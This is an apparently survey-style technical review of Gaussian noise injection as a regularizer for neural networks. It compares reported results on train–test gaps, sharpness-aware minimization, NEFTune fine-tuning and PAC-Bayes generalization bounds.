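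Orvieto and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs at each noise level, with three runs per level, and switched the noise off for the last 15 epochs so that the weights could settle. Without injected noise, the network classified about 94.4% of the test images correctly. Adding noise to all the weights at once improved test accuracy only when σ was very small, and reduced it when σ was above 0.1. Adding noise to one randomly chosen layer at a time raised accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, and the network tolerated much higher noise levels.

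A gain of 0.3 percentage points is 30 images out of 10,000, or about one in twenty of the baseline's mistakes. The paper calls this a sizable margin for such a strong baseline. But the gain comes from comparing test accuracy across several noise levels, so some of it may come from picking the best one. The paper plots test accuracy and the Hessian trace, but not training error.

The benefit was clearer in a setting designed for overfitting, where a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons was trained on only 1,024 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Layer-wise noise raised test accuracy, but noise in all the weights did not. On CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks without batch normalization showed the same pattern more weakly, at a single noise level of 0.005.

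Leblanc and colleagues found that noise barely reduced test error in text classification. They trained a fully connected network on each document's word frequencies, with rarer words weighted more heavily. Ordinary Gaussian weight noise lowered the test error from 8.43% to 8.37% on AG News, which has four classes of news articles, and from 11.10% to 11.04% on IMDB film reviews. The best of their more elaborate noise schemes lowered it by 0.11 points on each dataset.

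Their explanation is that word frequencies already produce a smooth loss, so blurring it adds little. Another possibility, based on the linear model, is that AG News has little overfitting to remove because it has 120,000 training articles. Comparing training errors across the data sets would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Leaving the noise on during testing

The ResNet-18 sweep looks quite different when the weights are also noisy at test time. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* reports test accuracy for every combination of training noise and evaluation noise, averaged over three trained networks and, for noisy evaluation, ten noise draws. Converted to error rates, three of the columns are:

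| Training σ | Clean test error | Test error at σ = 0.03 | Test error at σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.7% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| 0.02 | 21.1% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.03 | 21.0% | 24.2% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 21.3% | 23.7% | 43.5% |
| 0.06 | 22.0% | 24.0% | 40.7% |
| 0.07 | 22.8% | 24.8% | 40.6% |
| 0.08 | 23.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Test error measured without noise mostly rises as training noise increases. Test error under moderate noise has a shallow minimum at a training noise of about 0.05, and test error under strong noise is still falling at the highest training noise tested. The same networks can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether training noise helps, depending on how much noise is applied during testing.

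At each of the four nonzero test noise levels, the best training noise was stronger than the test noise. Its advantage over matching noise was only 0.01 points at σ = 0.02 but 2 points at σ = 0.07. At σ = 0.07 the best training level was also the highest one tried, so even stronger noise might do better. All these scores are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters chose each run's stopping epoch by its accuracy on the test images under noise.

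The paper also compares training and test performance for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At each evaluation noise level, the network trained at that level usually had the lowest training loss. The network trained at σ = 0.08 had the highest training loss at every evaluation level but generalized best at all of them. Stronger training noise thus worsened the fit to the training data and improved results on new data, as on the left side of the valley in the linear model. This pattern applies when the network is evaluated with noise, and the clean CIFAR-100 errors show that it need not hold when the noise is off.

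The number of epochs also matters. When the network trained on CIFAR-100 without noise, its clean test accuracy rose until training converged, but its accuracy under test noise of 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined. Strong training noise removed the decline, and extra epochs after convergence made no difference.

### Multiplicative noise on the inputs

*Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* includes an experiment on CIFAR-10 that varies the level of multiplicative input noise during training and tests without noise. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons gained a little test accuracy near σ = 0.2, even though its training already included dropout, label smoothing, and random crops and flips. Accuracy then fell steadily, to 49.9% at σ = 1.8. At that level, the random factor that multiplies each input value is negative in 29% of draws,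 which flips the value's sign.

A convolutional network with heavier dropout showed no gain at σ = 0.2, staying at its baseline accuracy of about 71%, then declined in the same way at higher noise. In a third experiment, five workers each trained a small network on noisy copies of MNIST images and periodically averaged their weights. Test accuracy fell as the noise grew, with no initial gain. It fell faster when each worker trained for more steps between averages, possibly because the workers had more time to fit the noise in their own copies.

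In a separate simulation, the paper trains a two-layer network on 500 artificial examples, adding noise of strength 0 to 2 to the inputs, and tracks the training loss on the clean inputs. In every run the loss fell quickly and then leveled off, at a higher value when the noise was stronger. Training error therefore rises with noise in this network, which has a nonlinear layer, as it does in the linear model.

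Membership inference attacks also give indirect evidence about the gap on CIFAR-10. In such an attack, someone who sees only the network's output probabilities tries to guess whether a particular image was in the training set. This is easier when the network behaves differently on training images and new ones, for example when it is more confident on training images. After 120 epochs of training without noise, the attack had an AUROC of 0.782, where 0.5 is random guessing. The AUROC fell to 0.692 at σ = 0.5, 0.585 at σ = 1.2 and 0.543 at σ = 1.8.

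The network behaved more similarly on training and test images as the noise grew. Most of the noise range is above the level where test accuracy starts to fall, so the classifier also got worse. The greater similarity may be worth the lost accuracy to someone who wants to protect the privacy of the training data.

### Splitting the change in the gap

Zhang and colleagues report both training and test accuracy, so readers can see where a narrower gap comes from. They fine-tuned ResNet-34, a larger version of ResNet-18, on three image collections: 100 classes of aircraft, 67 classes of indoor scenes, and retina photographs in five classes of eye disease. They compared plain training, ordinary weight noise, and paired noise, which averages the gradients at w + Z and w − Z. They chose σ from 0.008, 0.01 and 0.012 by cross-validation and ran each method five times.

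| Data set | Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Plain | 100.0% | 59.8% | 40.2 |
| Aircraft | Weight noise | 98.4% | 60.4% | 38.0 |
| Aircraft | Paired noise | 95.8% | 62.3% | 33.5 |
| Indoor scenes | Plain | 100.0% | 76.0% | 24.0 |
| Indoor scenes | Weight noise | 99.0% | 76.3% | 22.7 |
| Indoor scenes | Paired noise | 95.7% | 77.4% | 18.3 |
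| Retina | Plain | 100.0% | 61.7% | 38.3 |
| Retina | Weight noise | 100.0% | 62.3% | 37.7 |
| Retina | Paired noise | 100.0% | 66.6% | 33.4 |

Noise narrowed the gap in all six comparisons with plain training. On the aircraft images, ordinary weight noise narrowed it by 2.2 points, as training error rose by 1.6 points and test error fell by 0.6. Paired noise narrowed it by 6.7 points, as training error rose by 4.2 points and test error fell by 2.5. On the indoor scenes, paired noise narrowed the gap by 5.7 points, 4.3 of which came from higher training error. On these two data sets, paired noise narrowed the gap by about three or four times as much as it reduced test error, so the gap alone overstates the improvement on new images.

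The retina results are the reverse. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, so the 4.9-point change in the gap came entirely from test accuracy. The noise may still have raised the training cross-entropy without causing any training image to be misclassified.

The retina test set also has only 250 images, so 4.9 points is about 12 images, and the sampling error of a single network's accuracy is about 3 points. The spread of less than a point between the five runs does not include this error. The aircraft result is more reliable, with 3,333 test images and a sampling error of about 0.8 points.

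Ordinary weight noise improves results on test images by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it has no clear advantage over plain training, and the run-to-run variation of up to 0.8 points supports them. However, the comparison covers only three values of σ between 0.008 and 0.012, so it would miss a minimum in test error at a much lower or higher σ.

They also tried Laplace and uniform noise, which gave about the same results as Gaussian noise, and binomial noise, which ruined the network. Even when paired, binomial noise gave a training accuracy of 20.1% and a test accuracy of 14.3% on the aircraft images. This gap of 5.8 points is the smallest of any method on that data set.

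In a second comparison, paired noise gave higher test accuracy than plain training on five of six data sets, by 1.5 to 4.8 points. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, plain training was more accurate by 1.9 points, 80.0% to 78.1%.

### Noise in the activations

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's MNIST sweep plots both training and test loss against activation noise level, but with one network per level. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (Eftekhari and Papyan, 2025) reports larger experiments, with six seeds for each result. These measured only validation accuracy, so they can show better performance on new data but not a narrower gap between training and test error.

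Their method adds two steps to batch normalization and similar layers. The first, called a power transform, stretches or compresses the values in each channel to make their distribution closer to a Gaussian. The second adds noise during training:

$$y_i = x_i + \xi\, s\, z_i, \qquad s = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N |x_i - \bar x|.$$

Here $z_i$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, N is the number of values in the channel across the batch, and $\bar x$ is their average. The experimenter sets ξ, and the noise level is σ = ξs. For Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1, s is about 0.8, so ξ = 0.5 gives σ = 0.4. Since s grows with the spread of the channel, the network cannot weaken the noise by making its activations larger.

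Without data augmentation, the two steps together raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 88.9% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.0% to 65.8% on CIFAR-100. On STL-10, which has few labeled images, ResNet-34 went from 58.8% to 63.9%. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, gained 1.2 to 5.9 points on five data sets even with data augmentation, so augmentation doesn't always remove the benefit of a method like this.

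Only part of these gains comes from the noise. Eftekhari and Papyan retrained some of the networks with the transform but without the noise, and found that each step contributed to the improvement. They also compared three kinds of noise after the transform, using ResNet-34 on STL-10. Noise scaled to each channel gave higher accuracy than either Gaussian dropout or additive noise of the same level in every channel.

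They suggest that Gaussian dropout does worse because its random factor also multiplies the gradients during backpropagation, which additive noise does not do. This fits what Camuto, Wang and colleagues found, that multiplicative noise can give gradients heavier tails than additive noise does. The comparison does not test the explanation directly, and it includes only one network and one data set.

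## How does Gaussian noise compare with other regularizers?

Ferianc and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with many other regularizers on images, text and tabular data. For image classification, they count 12 changes to training as "noise", including Gaussian noise in four places, dropout, random image cropping and flipping, and AugMix, which applies random chains of image-processing operations.

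They first tuned the learning rate and weight decay of a network without noise. Keeping both fixed, they ran 50 trials for each kind of noise to find its best settings. They chose the settings with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and retrained the network with them using three seeds. They used a small fully connected network for SVHN and a ResNet-18 for the other image datasets.

The table gives test errors for plain training and eight of the 12 methods. The last column gives the average rank over the four data sets, with plain training and all 12 methods ranked by error on each and 1 the best.

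| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 16.3% | 12.0% | 44.7% | 54.2% | 9.6 |
| Crops and flips | 14.7% | 5.4% | 26.5% | 39.7% | 1.8 |
| AugMix | 12.3% | 7.5% | 30.1% | 42.5% | 1.8 |
| Dropout | 13.8% | 8.9% | 41.5% | 43.3% | 3.0 |
| Shrink and perturb | 16.2% | 10.7% | 35.9% | 49.7% | 4.5 |
| Gaussian, activations | 16.3% | 11.4% | 44.6% | 54.0% | 7.9 |
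| Gaussian, weights | 16.6% | 10.5% | 43.0% | 54.2% | 8.3 |
| Gaussian, inputs | 16.5% | 12.0% | 44.3% | 53.3% | 9.0 |
| Gaussian, gradients | 17.6% | 16.4% | 45.3% | 60.0% | 12.5 |

Gaussian noise in the inputs, activations or weights rarely changed the error by more than a point. The largest reductions were 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100, both from weight noise. Gradient noise increased the error on all four data sets. Shrink and perturb, which occasionally shrinks all the weights and adds very weak Gaussian noise to them, did much better than any method that used only Gaussian noise.

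The tuning procedure adds some uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, the noise-free network had an error of 41.0% with the settings tuned on CIFAR-10, 3.7 points lower than with the settings tuned on CIFAR-100 itself. This is probably because the search minimized cross-entropy, which need not give the lowest error rate. With the CIFAR-10 settings, weight noise lowered the CIFAR-100 error by another 3.8 points, so its benefit depends heavily on the other settings.

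Ferianc and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two text data sets. In three of the four cases, Gaussian noise in the inputs, activations or weights changed the error by at most 0.3 percentage points. In the fourth, it raised the error by 0.5 to 2 points. They list dropout among the best methods for text, but it raised the convolutional network's error on news articles from 35.7% to 39.2%. Their ranking also counts calibration and cross-entropy, and dropout improved both measures on the film reviews.

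In tabular regression, where the network predicts a number from a row of measurements, the top three methods were Gaussian noise added to the weights, the activations and the inputs, in that order, but most of the differences were small. On three of the five data sets, the mean squared error was the same to two decimals with each kind of noise as without any. On the Boston house prices, it fell from 0.13 to 0.12 with weight noise and to 0.11 with input noise. The only large gain was on a data set about yachts, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 or 0.03, but the noise-free error there had a standard deviation of 0.07 over three runs. The evidence for Gaussian noise in tabular regression therefore comes mostly from one data set with an unstable baseline.

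These are all comparisons of test performance. Without the training errors, they do not show which method narrows the train–test gap most.

### Noise in the worst direction

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also perturbs the weights before computing a gradient, but it looks for the most harmful perturbation instead of drawing a random one. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (2022) gives its objective as

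$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\varepsilon),$$

where ρ is the longest perturbation allowed. To first order, the worst perturbation points straight uphill:

$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}.$$

Each step computes the gradient at the weights w, moves a distance ρ uphill, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update w.

Gaussian noise and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) penalize different kinds of curvature. Gaussian noise penalizes the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. SAM penalizes the largest rise in loss within distance ρ, which at a minimum is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. Suppose one minimum has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10, and another has 100 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 1. The traces are 10 and 100, so the noise penalty is smaller at the first minimum. The largest eigenvalues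 are 10 and 1, so SAM's penalty is smaller at the second.

Gaussian weight noise is also much longer than SAM's perturbation. With σ = 0.01 on 11 million weights, the noise has a length of about 33. The 2022 paper tested SAM with perturbations of length ρ from 0.01 to 0.5, in a network whose weights had a total length of 80 before training. Most directions in weight space are nearly flat, so a random step has to be far longer than an uphill step to raise the loss by the same amount.

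SAM needs two gradients per step, which takes twice the computation of ordinary training or of weight noise with a single draw. The paired noise of Zhang and colleagues also needs two gradients, but these can be computed in parallel, while SAM must compute its first gradient before its second.

Experiments comparing random noise with worst-case perturbation have mixed results. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) found that random noise improved accuracy much more efficiently than worst-case perturbation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers and found that paired noise gave up to 2.4 points higher test accuracy than earlier sharpness-reducing methods, including SAM. It also lowered the Hessian's trace by 15.8% and its largest eigenvalue by 9.7%, even though SAM targets that eigenvalue.

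In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, SAM did better than training with random noise on CIFAR-100 when the test noise was weak, and worse when it was strong. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAM's advantage came from a smaller generalization gap, not from fitting the noisy training objective better.

SAM may itself depend on randomness. In practice it computes the uphill direction from one batch, so that direction is the gradient on the whole training set plus a random deviation due to the choice of batch. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) separates the two and finds that the deviation produces most of the benefit, while the full gradient contributes little and may do harm. That would make SAM closer to noise injection than its objective suggests, although the noise comes from the data and is far from Gaussian. In a review of earlier work, *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*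 (2026) notes that SAM can improve generalization through effects other than reducing sharpness.

### Weight decay, early stopping and dropout

Weight decay penalizes every weight equally, regardless of the data, while the noise penalty in a deep network depends on how sensitive the output is to each weight or activation. Ferianc and colleagues tuned weight decay before adding noise, so the gains in their tables are beyond what tuned weight decay achieves.

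Early stopping, which ends training before the network has fully fitted the data, has an effect in linear regression much like that of input noise. Consider a direction along which the inputs have variance λ. Training with input noise reaches a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the noise-free weight in that direction. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after t steps reaches 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t. With η = 0.01 and 100 steps, the matching noise level is σ = 1/√(ηt) = 1:

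| Variance λ | Fraction reached with input noise | Fraction reached with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Early stopping and Gaussian noise both limit learning along the directions in which the inputs vary least. Early stopping takes less computation than full training, while noise takes the same number of steps as full training plus a search for σ. But strong noise can make the stopping time less important, as it did for accuracy under test noise on CIFAR-100 in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*.

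Dropout clearly outperformed Gaussian activation noise on images in the comparison by Ferianc and colleagues, but the Gaussian noise may have been too weak. Their search allowed any dropout rate from 0 to 1 but limited the Gaussian noise level to 0.1, which is roughly as strong as dropping 1% of the activations if a typical activation is about 1. In contrast, Eftekhari and Papyan found that scaled additive noise outperformed Gaussian dropout on STL-10.

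### Do the gains add up?

Combining regularizers usually helps, but by less than the sum of their separate gains. On CIFAR-100, Ferianc and colleagues lowered the error by 18.2 points with crops and flips, by 14.6 with AugMix, and by 20.0 with both. On SVHN, the combination was slightly worse than AugMix alone. Across all tasks, combining the two best methods improved the average rank over plain training by 4.75 places, and adding a third reduced the improvement to 3.69.

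In tabular regression, the two best methods were adding Gaussian noise to the weights and adding it to the activations. Using both together on the Boston house prices gave an error of 0.15, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 when used separately and 0.13 without noise.

Zhang and colleagues had more success in fine-tuning. They combined paired noise with data augmentation and a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. This lowered the Hessian trace by 13.6% and the test loss by 16.3%, averaged over six tasks.

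In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) add noise to all the training images for one epoch after every five clean ones. In the noisy epochs, they rescale each gradient to 0.4 times the average size of the gradients in the last clean epoch. Their method adds almost no computation, whereas sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) doubles it.

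They trained a WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, from scratch on CIFAR-100, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. These are the errors on clean test images, averaged over five seeds:

| Training method | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.7% | 25.8% | 20.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 25.5% | 19.5% |
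| SAM | 25.0% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| SAM and Gaussian noise | 24.8% | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| AugMix | 25.2% | 23.8% | 17.8% |
| AugMix and Gaussian noise | 24.9% | 23.7% | 17.5% |

On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise alone lowered the error by 0.8 points, SAM alone by 0.7, and the two together by 0.9. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.4 points, so adding noise to SAM had no measurable benefit. On ImageNet, SAM and AugMix both outperformed the noise, and adding noise to them improved results by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

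The noise had a larger effect on corrupted images, such as blurred or snowy ones. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, it lowered the average error from 52.6% to 47.5%. When Wiemann and colleagues stopped rescaling the gradients, the noisy epochs had more influence. The error on corrupted images fell further, to 43.1%, but the error on clean images rose to 27.6%, higher than with plain training.

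The on-off schedule gave better accuracy on both clean and noisy test images than six other schedules, including constant noise, steadily decaying noise and noise only in the second half of training. That comparison used impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, so the result may not carry over to Gaussian noise.

### Noise in language-model fine-tuning

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fine-tuned a language model to follow instructions while adding noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the network's input. For a text of L tokens with d numbers each, they drew every noise entry uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by α/√(Ld). With α = 5, 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, the noise changes each number by at most 0.0035.

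"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" reports tests on LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with an older OpenAI model's on 805 prompts. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 29.8% of the time when it was trained without noise and 64.7% when it was trained with noise. Averaged over four training sets, noise raised this rate from 57.7% to 72.8%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

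Jain and colleagues also measured the loss with the noise switched off. Training with noise clearly raised the loss on the Alpaca training data and slightly lowered it on a second set of instructions. The gap between the two therefore narrowed mainly because the model fitted its training data less closely. Its answers to training prompts also shared fewer word sequences with the training answers. The second set came from a different collection, so the difference between the losses is not a train–test gap in the usual sense.

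The noise also made answers much longer, from 375 characters on average to 1,062 after training on Alpaca, and automatic judges tend to prefer long answers. To test whether length explained the higher scores, Jain and colleagues prompted a noise-free version of the older LLaMA-1 for long answers. This raised its score from 32.4% to at most 48.0%, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with noise. In a small blind test, they compared pairs of answers themselves and preferred the noisy model's in 88 of 140 cases, with 22 ties. Length probably explains some of the improvement but not all of it. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Jain and colleagues tried three noise strengths and reported the one that scored best on the same 805 prompts.

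Gaussian noise worked slightly less well than uniform noise. With ChatGPT as the judge, the Alpaca score was 48.3% without noise, 62.6% with uniform noise and 60.9% with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise produced even longer answers than uniform noise.

*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested NEFTune at five strengths, from α = 5 to α = 45, while adapting a language model to a specialized domain, and none of the five improved accuracy. This is consistent with the original finding that the noise changes the style and detail of free-form answers but not multiple-choice scores.

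Other papers add the noise elsewhere or use it for a different task. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding noise to selected transformer layers, chosen by the behavior of their activations, to reduce false statements. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) trains a model with noisy embeddings to find names, dates and amounts in 1,693 financial sentences. That task is closer to domain adaptation than to open-ended chat, so the large gains on Alpaca are a poor guide to the noise's effect there.

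### Test data from a different source

Corrupted images and X-rays from other hospitals are out-of-distribution data, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training set. An ordinary test set is in-distribution. If $R_O$ is the error on out-of-distribution data, the total drop in performance from training splits into two parts:

$$R_O - R_S = (R_T - R_S) + (R_O - R_T).$$

The train–test gap is different from the gap between error on ordinary test images and error on corrupted ones. Both of those sets are new to the network, so the second gap measures the effect of corruption, not how closely the network has fitted its training examples. It can grow while the network improves on both sets. On CIFAR-10, crops and flips lowered the ordinary test error from 12.0% to 5.4% and the error on corrupted images from 32.3% to 27.9%, but the difference between the two grew from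 20.3 to 22.5 points.

*Noise Injection*, published in November 2025, tests noise on classifiers that distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia in chest X-rays. The training set has only 509 images, from one Spanish hospital network. The classifier is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and only its final part is trained further. Each training image receives random noise of several kinds, including Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With or without noise, training ends when the score on a validation set stops improving, so any gain from the noise is in addition to the effect of early stopping.

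The results are averages over 31 seeds. Accuracy on 97 new images from the same hospital network was 77% with or without noise. On 849 images from American and German sources, noise raised accuracy from 71% to 79%. Noise also raised AUROC on these outside images from 0.827 to 0.879, but lowered it on the same-network images from 0.886 to 0.858. The classifier trained with noise therefore ranked images from unfamiliar hospitals slightly better than images from its own. The paper reports the AUROC gap as an absolute difference, which fell from 0.060 to 0.021 and doesn't show that the gap changed sign.

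When the COVID-19 and pneumonia images in the training set came from unrelated hospital networks, noise still helped, but a large gap remained. With such data, a classifier can separate the two diseases by differences between the hospitals' images that have nothing to do with either disease. Those differences also appear in new images from the same hospitals, so the classifier can have a small train–test gap and still fail on images from other hospitals.

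## Why might a network that tolerates noise generalize?

Suppose a network still classifies its training images correctly after random changes to its weights. The exact values of the weights then can't matter much, and training needs to fix them only roughly. That leaves less room for memorizing accidents of the training set than if every weight had to be right to many decimal places. PAC-Bayes theory turns this argument into a generalization bound. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee holds with a stated probability and up to a stated error.)

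### The PAC-Bayes bound

The theory compares two probability distributions over the weights. The experimenter fixes the prior P before seeing the training data, while the posterior Q can depend on the data in any way. To apply the theory to weight noise, let Q be the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise of level σ, and let P be the same noise around a point w₀ chosen in advance, such as the random initial weights. A draw from Q is the trained network with one random perturbation of its weights. $R_S(Q)$ is the training error averaged over such draws, and $R_D(Q)$ is the error on the whole data distribution, averaged in the same way.

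The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q is from P. It is the average, over weights v drawn from Q, of the log-ratio of the two probability densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right].$$

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every Q satisfies

$$R_D(Q) \le R_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

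*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives this form from a tighter inequality that Maurer proved in 2004. Without training, Q would equal P and the KL divergence would be zero. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root would be 0.0095, which is ordinary sampling error. Training moves Q away from P, and the allowed gap grows with the KL divergence.

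For two Gaussians with the same σ, the divergence is easy to work out. For a single weight, the log-ratio at v = w + z is

$$\frac{(w - w_0 + z)^2 - z^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and averaging over z leaves (w − w₀)²/(2σ²). Adding up all the weights gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P) = \frac{\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The bound depends on how far training moved the weights, measured in units of the noise, rather than on the number of weights, so it can work for networks with more weights than training examples.

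Take 50,000 examples, 95% confidence and a distance of 10 between w and w₀:

| σ | KL divergence | Allowed gap | Limit on the noisy network's error if its training error is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 125,000 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 0.11 | 0.025 |

The third column comes from the square-root formula, which gives a vacuous bound at σ = 0.02. The last column uses Maurer's inequality directly. If the noisy network makes no training errors, its error on new data is at most 1 − e^(−K), where K is the numerator under the square root, divided by n. At σ = 0.02 this bound is below 1, but random guessing among ten classes already has an error rate of 0.9.

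The experimenter also has to fix the prior's σ in advance, but can fix several priors, one for each σ of interest, and divide δ among them. With three values of σ, this adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to a numerator in the thousands.

### What a larger σ costs

The table seems to recommend as much noise as possible, but more noise also raises the noisy network's training error. For a smooth loss, the increase is about ½σ² times the Hessian trace T when σ is small. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that the same bound applies to it. Ignoring the logarithm, noise then adds two terms to the clean training loss:

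$$\tfrac12\sigma^2 T + \frac{\lVert w-w_0\rVert}{2\sigma\sqrt n}.$$

The first term grows with σ and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when σ³ = ‖w − w₀‖/(2T√n). With the same distance and number of examples as before:

| Hessian trace | Best σ | Sum of the two terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A flatter minimum tolerates more noise, which lowers the KL divergence and gives a tighter guarantee.

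### The first useful bounds for modern networks

In the early 2000s, Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden neurons. Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) gave the first non-vacuous bound for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained weights, they minimized the bound by gradient descent, adjusting the weights and a separate noise level for each weight. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

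Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons and about 471,000 weights on random labels, which it can only memorize.

| | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training error | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Clean test error | 0.018 | 0.508 |
| Noisy training error | 0.028 | 0.112 |
| Noisy test error | 0.034 | 0.503 |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.161 | 1.352 |

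Before noise was added, both networks fit their training labels almost perfectly, so training error alone does not distinguish them. But the KL divergence is 39 times larger for the random labels, even though the noisy network also fits them worse. Across six architectures trained on the real labels, with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223. These bounds show that the networks generalize, but they are about five to six times the noisy test error.

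### How tight the bounds are now

According to *Escaping Parameter Space*, the tightest error bound for a noisy network on ten-class MNIST is about 2.3%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained it in 2021 for a network with a test error of about 1.4%. Much of the progress since 2017 comes from priors that depend on part of the training data. García-Pérez and colleagues object that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the posterior then barely moves from the prior. The procedure amounts to training on one part of the data and testing on the rest, so noise tolerance explains little of the result.

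With Gaussian priors that ignore the data, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained bounds of 0.315 on MNIST and 0.738 on CIFAR-10, the latter for a four-layer network with about 10,000 weights. A four-layer network with about 316,000 weights gave 0.758 on CIFAR-10, but with these priors the bounds are vacuous for networks with nine or more layers. The researchers describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones on that data set, but *Escaping Parameter Space* lists a bound of about 58.2% that Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by compressing a network.

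*Escaping Parameter Space* itself gets tighter bounds on test error without noise. Its method trains five extra networks, each with a fifth of the data held out. On the held-out images, it measures how well the nearest neighbors in the last hidden layer predict the label and how often they agree with the network. The bound also includes a term for disagreement between the extra networks and the one trained on all the data. For clean networks, the bounds are 2.6% on MNIST and 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where the test errors are 0.6% and 4.3%.

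The same paper suggests why weight-noise bounds are often loose. Adding noise of σ = 0.01 to the weights of a trained ResNet-18 lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%. A nearest-neighbor classifier that uses the noisy network's last hidden layer still reaches 84%, so much of the damage happens in the final linear layer. A PAC-Bayes bound at this noise level starts from the noisy network's error of about a third. With 50,000 examples and the square-root formula, the bound would stay below 1 only if training had moved the weights a Euclidean distance of less than about 3.

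### A bound that depends on the Hessian trace

Zhang and colleagues choose σ inside the proof, so that it does not appear in the final bound. Their setting is fine-tuning, with the prior centred on the pretrained weights. The leading terms of their theorem are

$$L_D(w) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L_S(w) + (1+\epsilon)\sqrt{\frac{C\alpha r^2}{n}},$$

where $L_D$ is the loss on the whole distribution and ε is any small positive constant. C is the largest value the loss can take, r is the radius of the region around the pretrained weights in which fine-tuning stays, and n is the number of training examples. The remaining symbol, α, is an upper limit on the Hessian trace. The theorem also requires a loss whose second derivatives change smoothly with the weights.

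The proof uses a version of PAC-Bayes in which the KL divergence appears without a square root. In exchange, the training loss is multiplied by 1 + ε, which adds little when that loss is small. Apart from constants, noise now adds σ²α from the curvature and Cr²/(σ²n) from the KL divergence. The product of these terms does not depend on σ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives √(Cαr²/n). With a trace of 10, a distance of 10, C = 1 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.14, compared with 0.26 from the square-root version.

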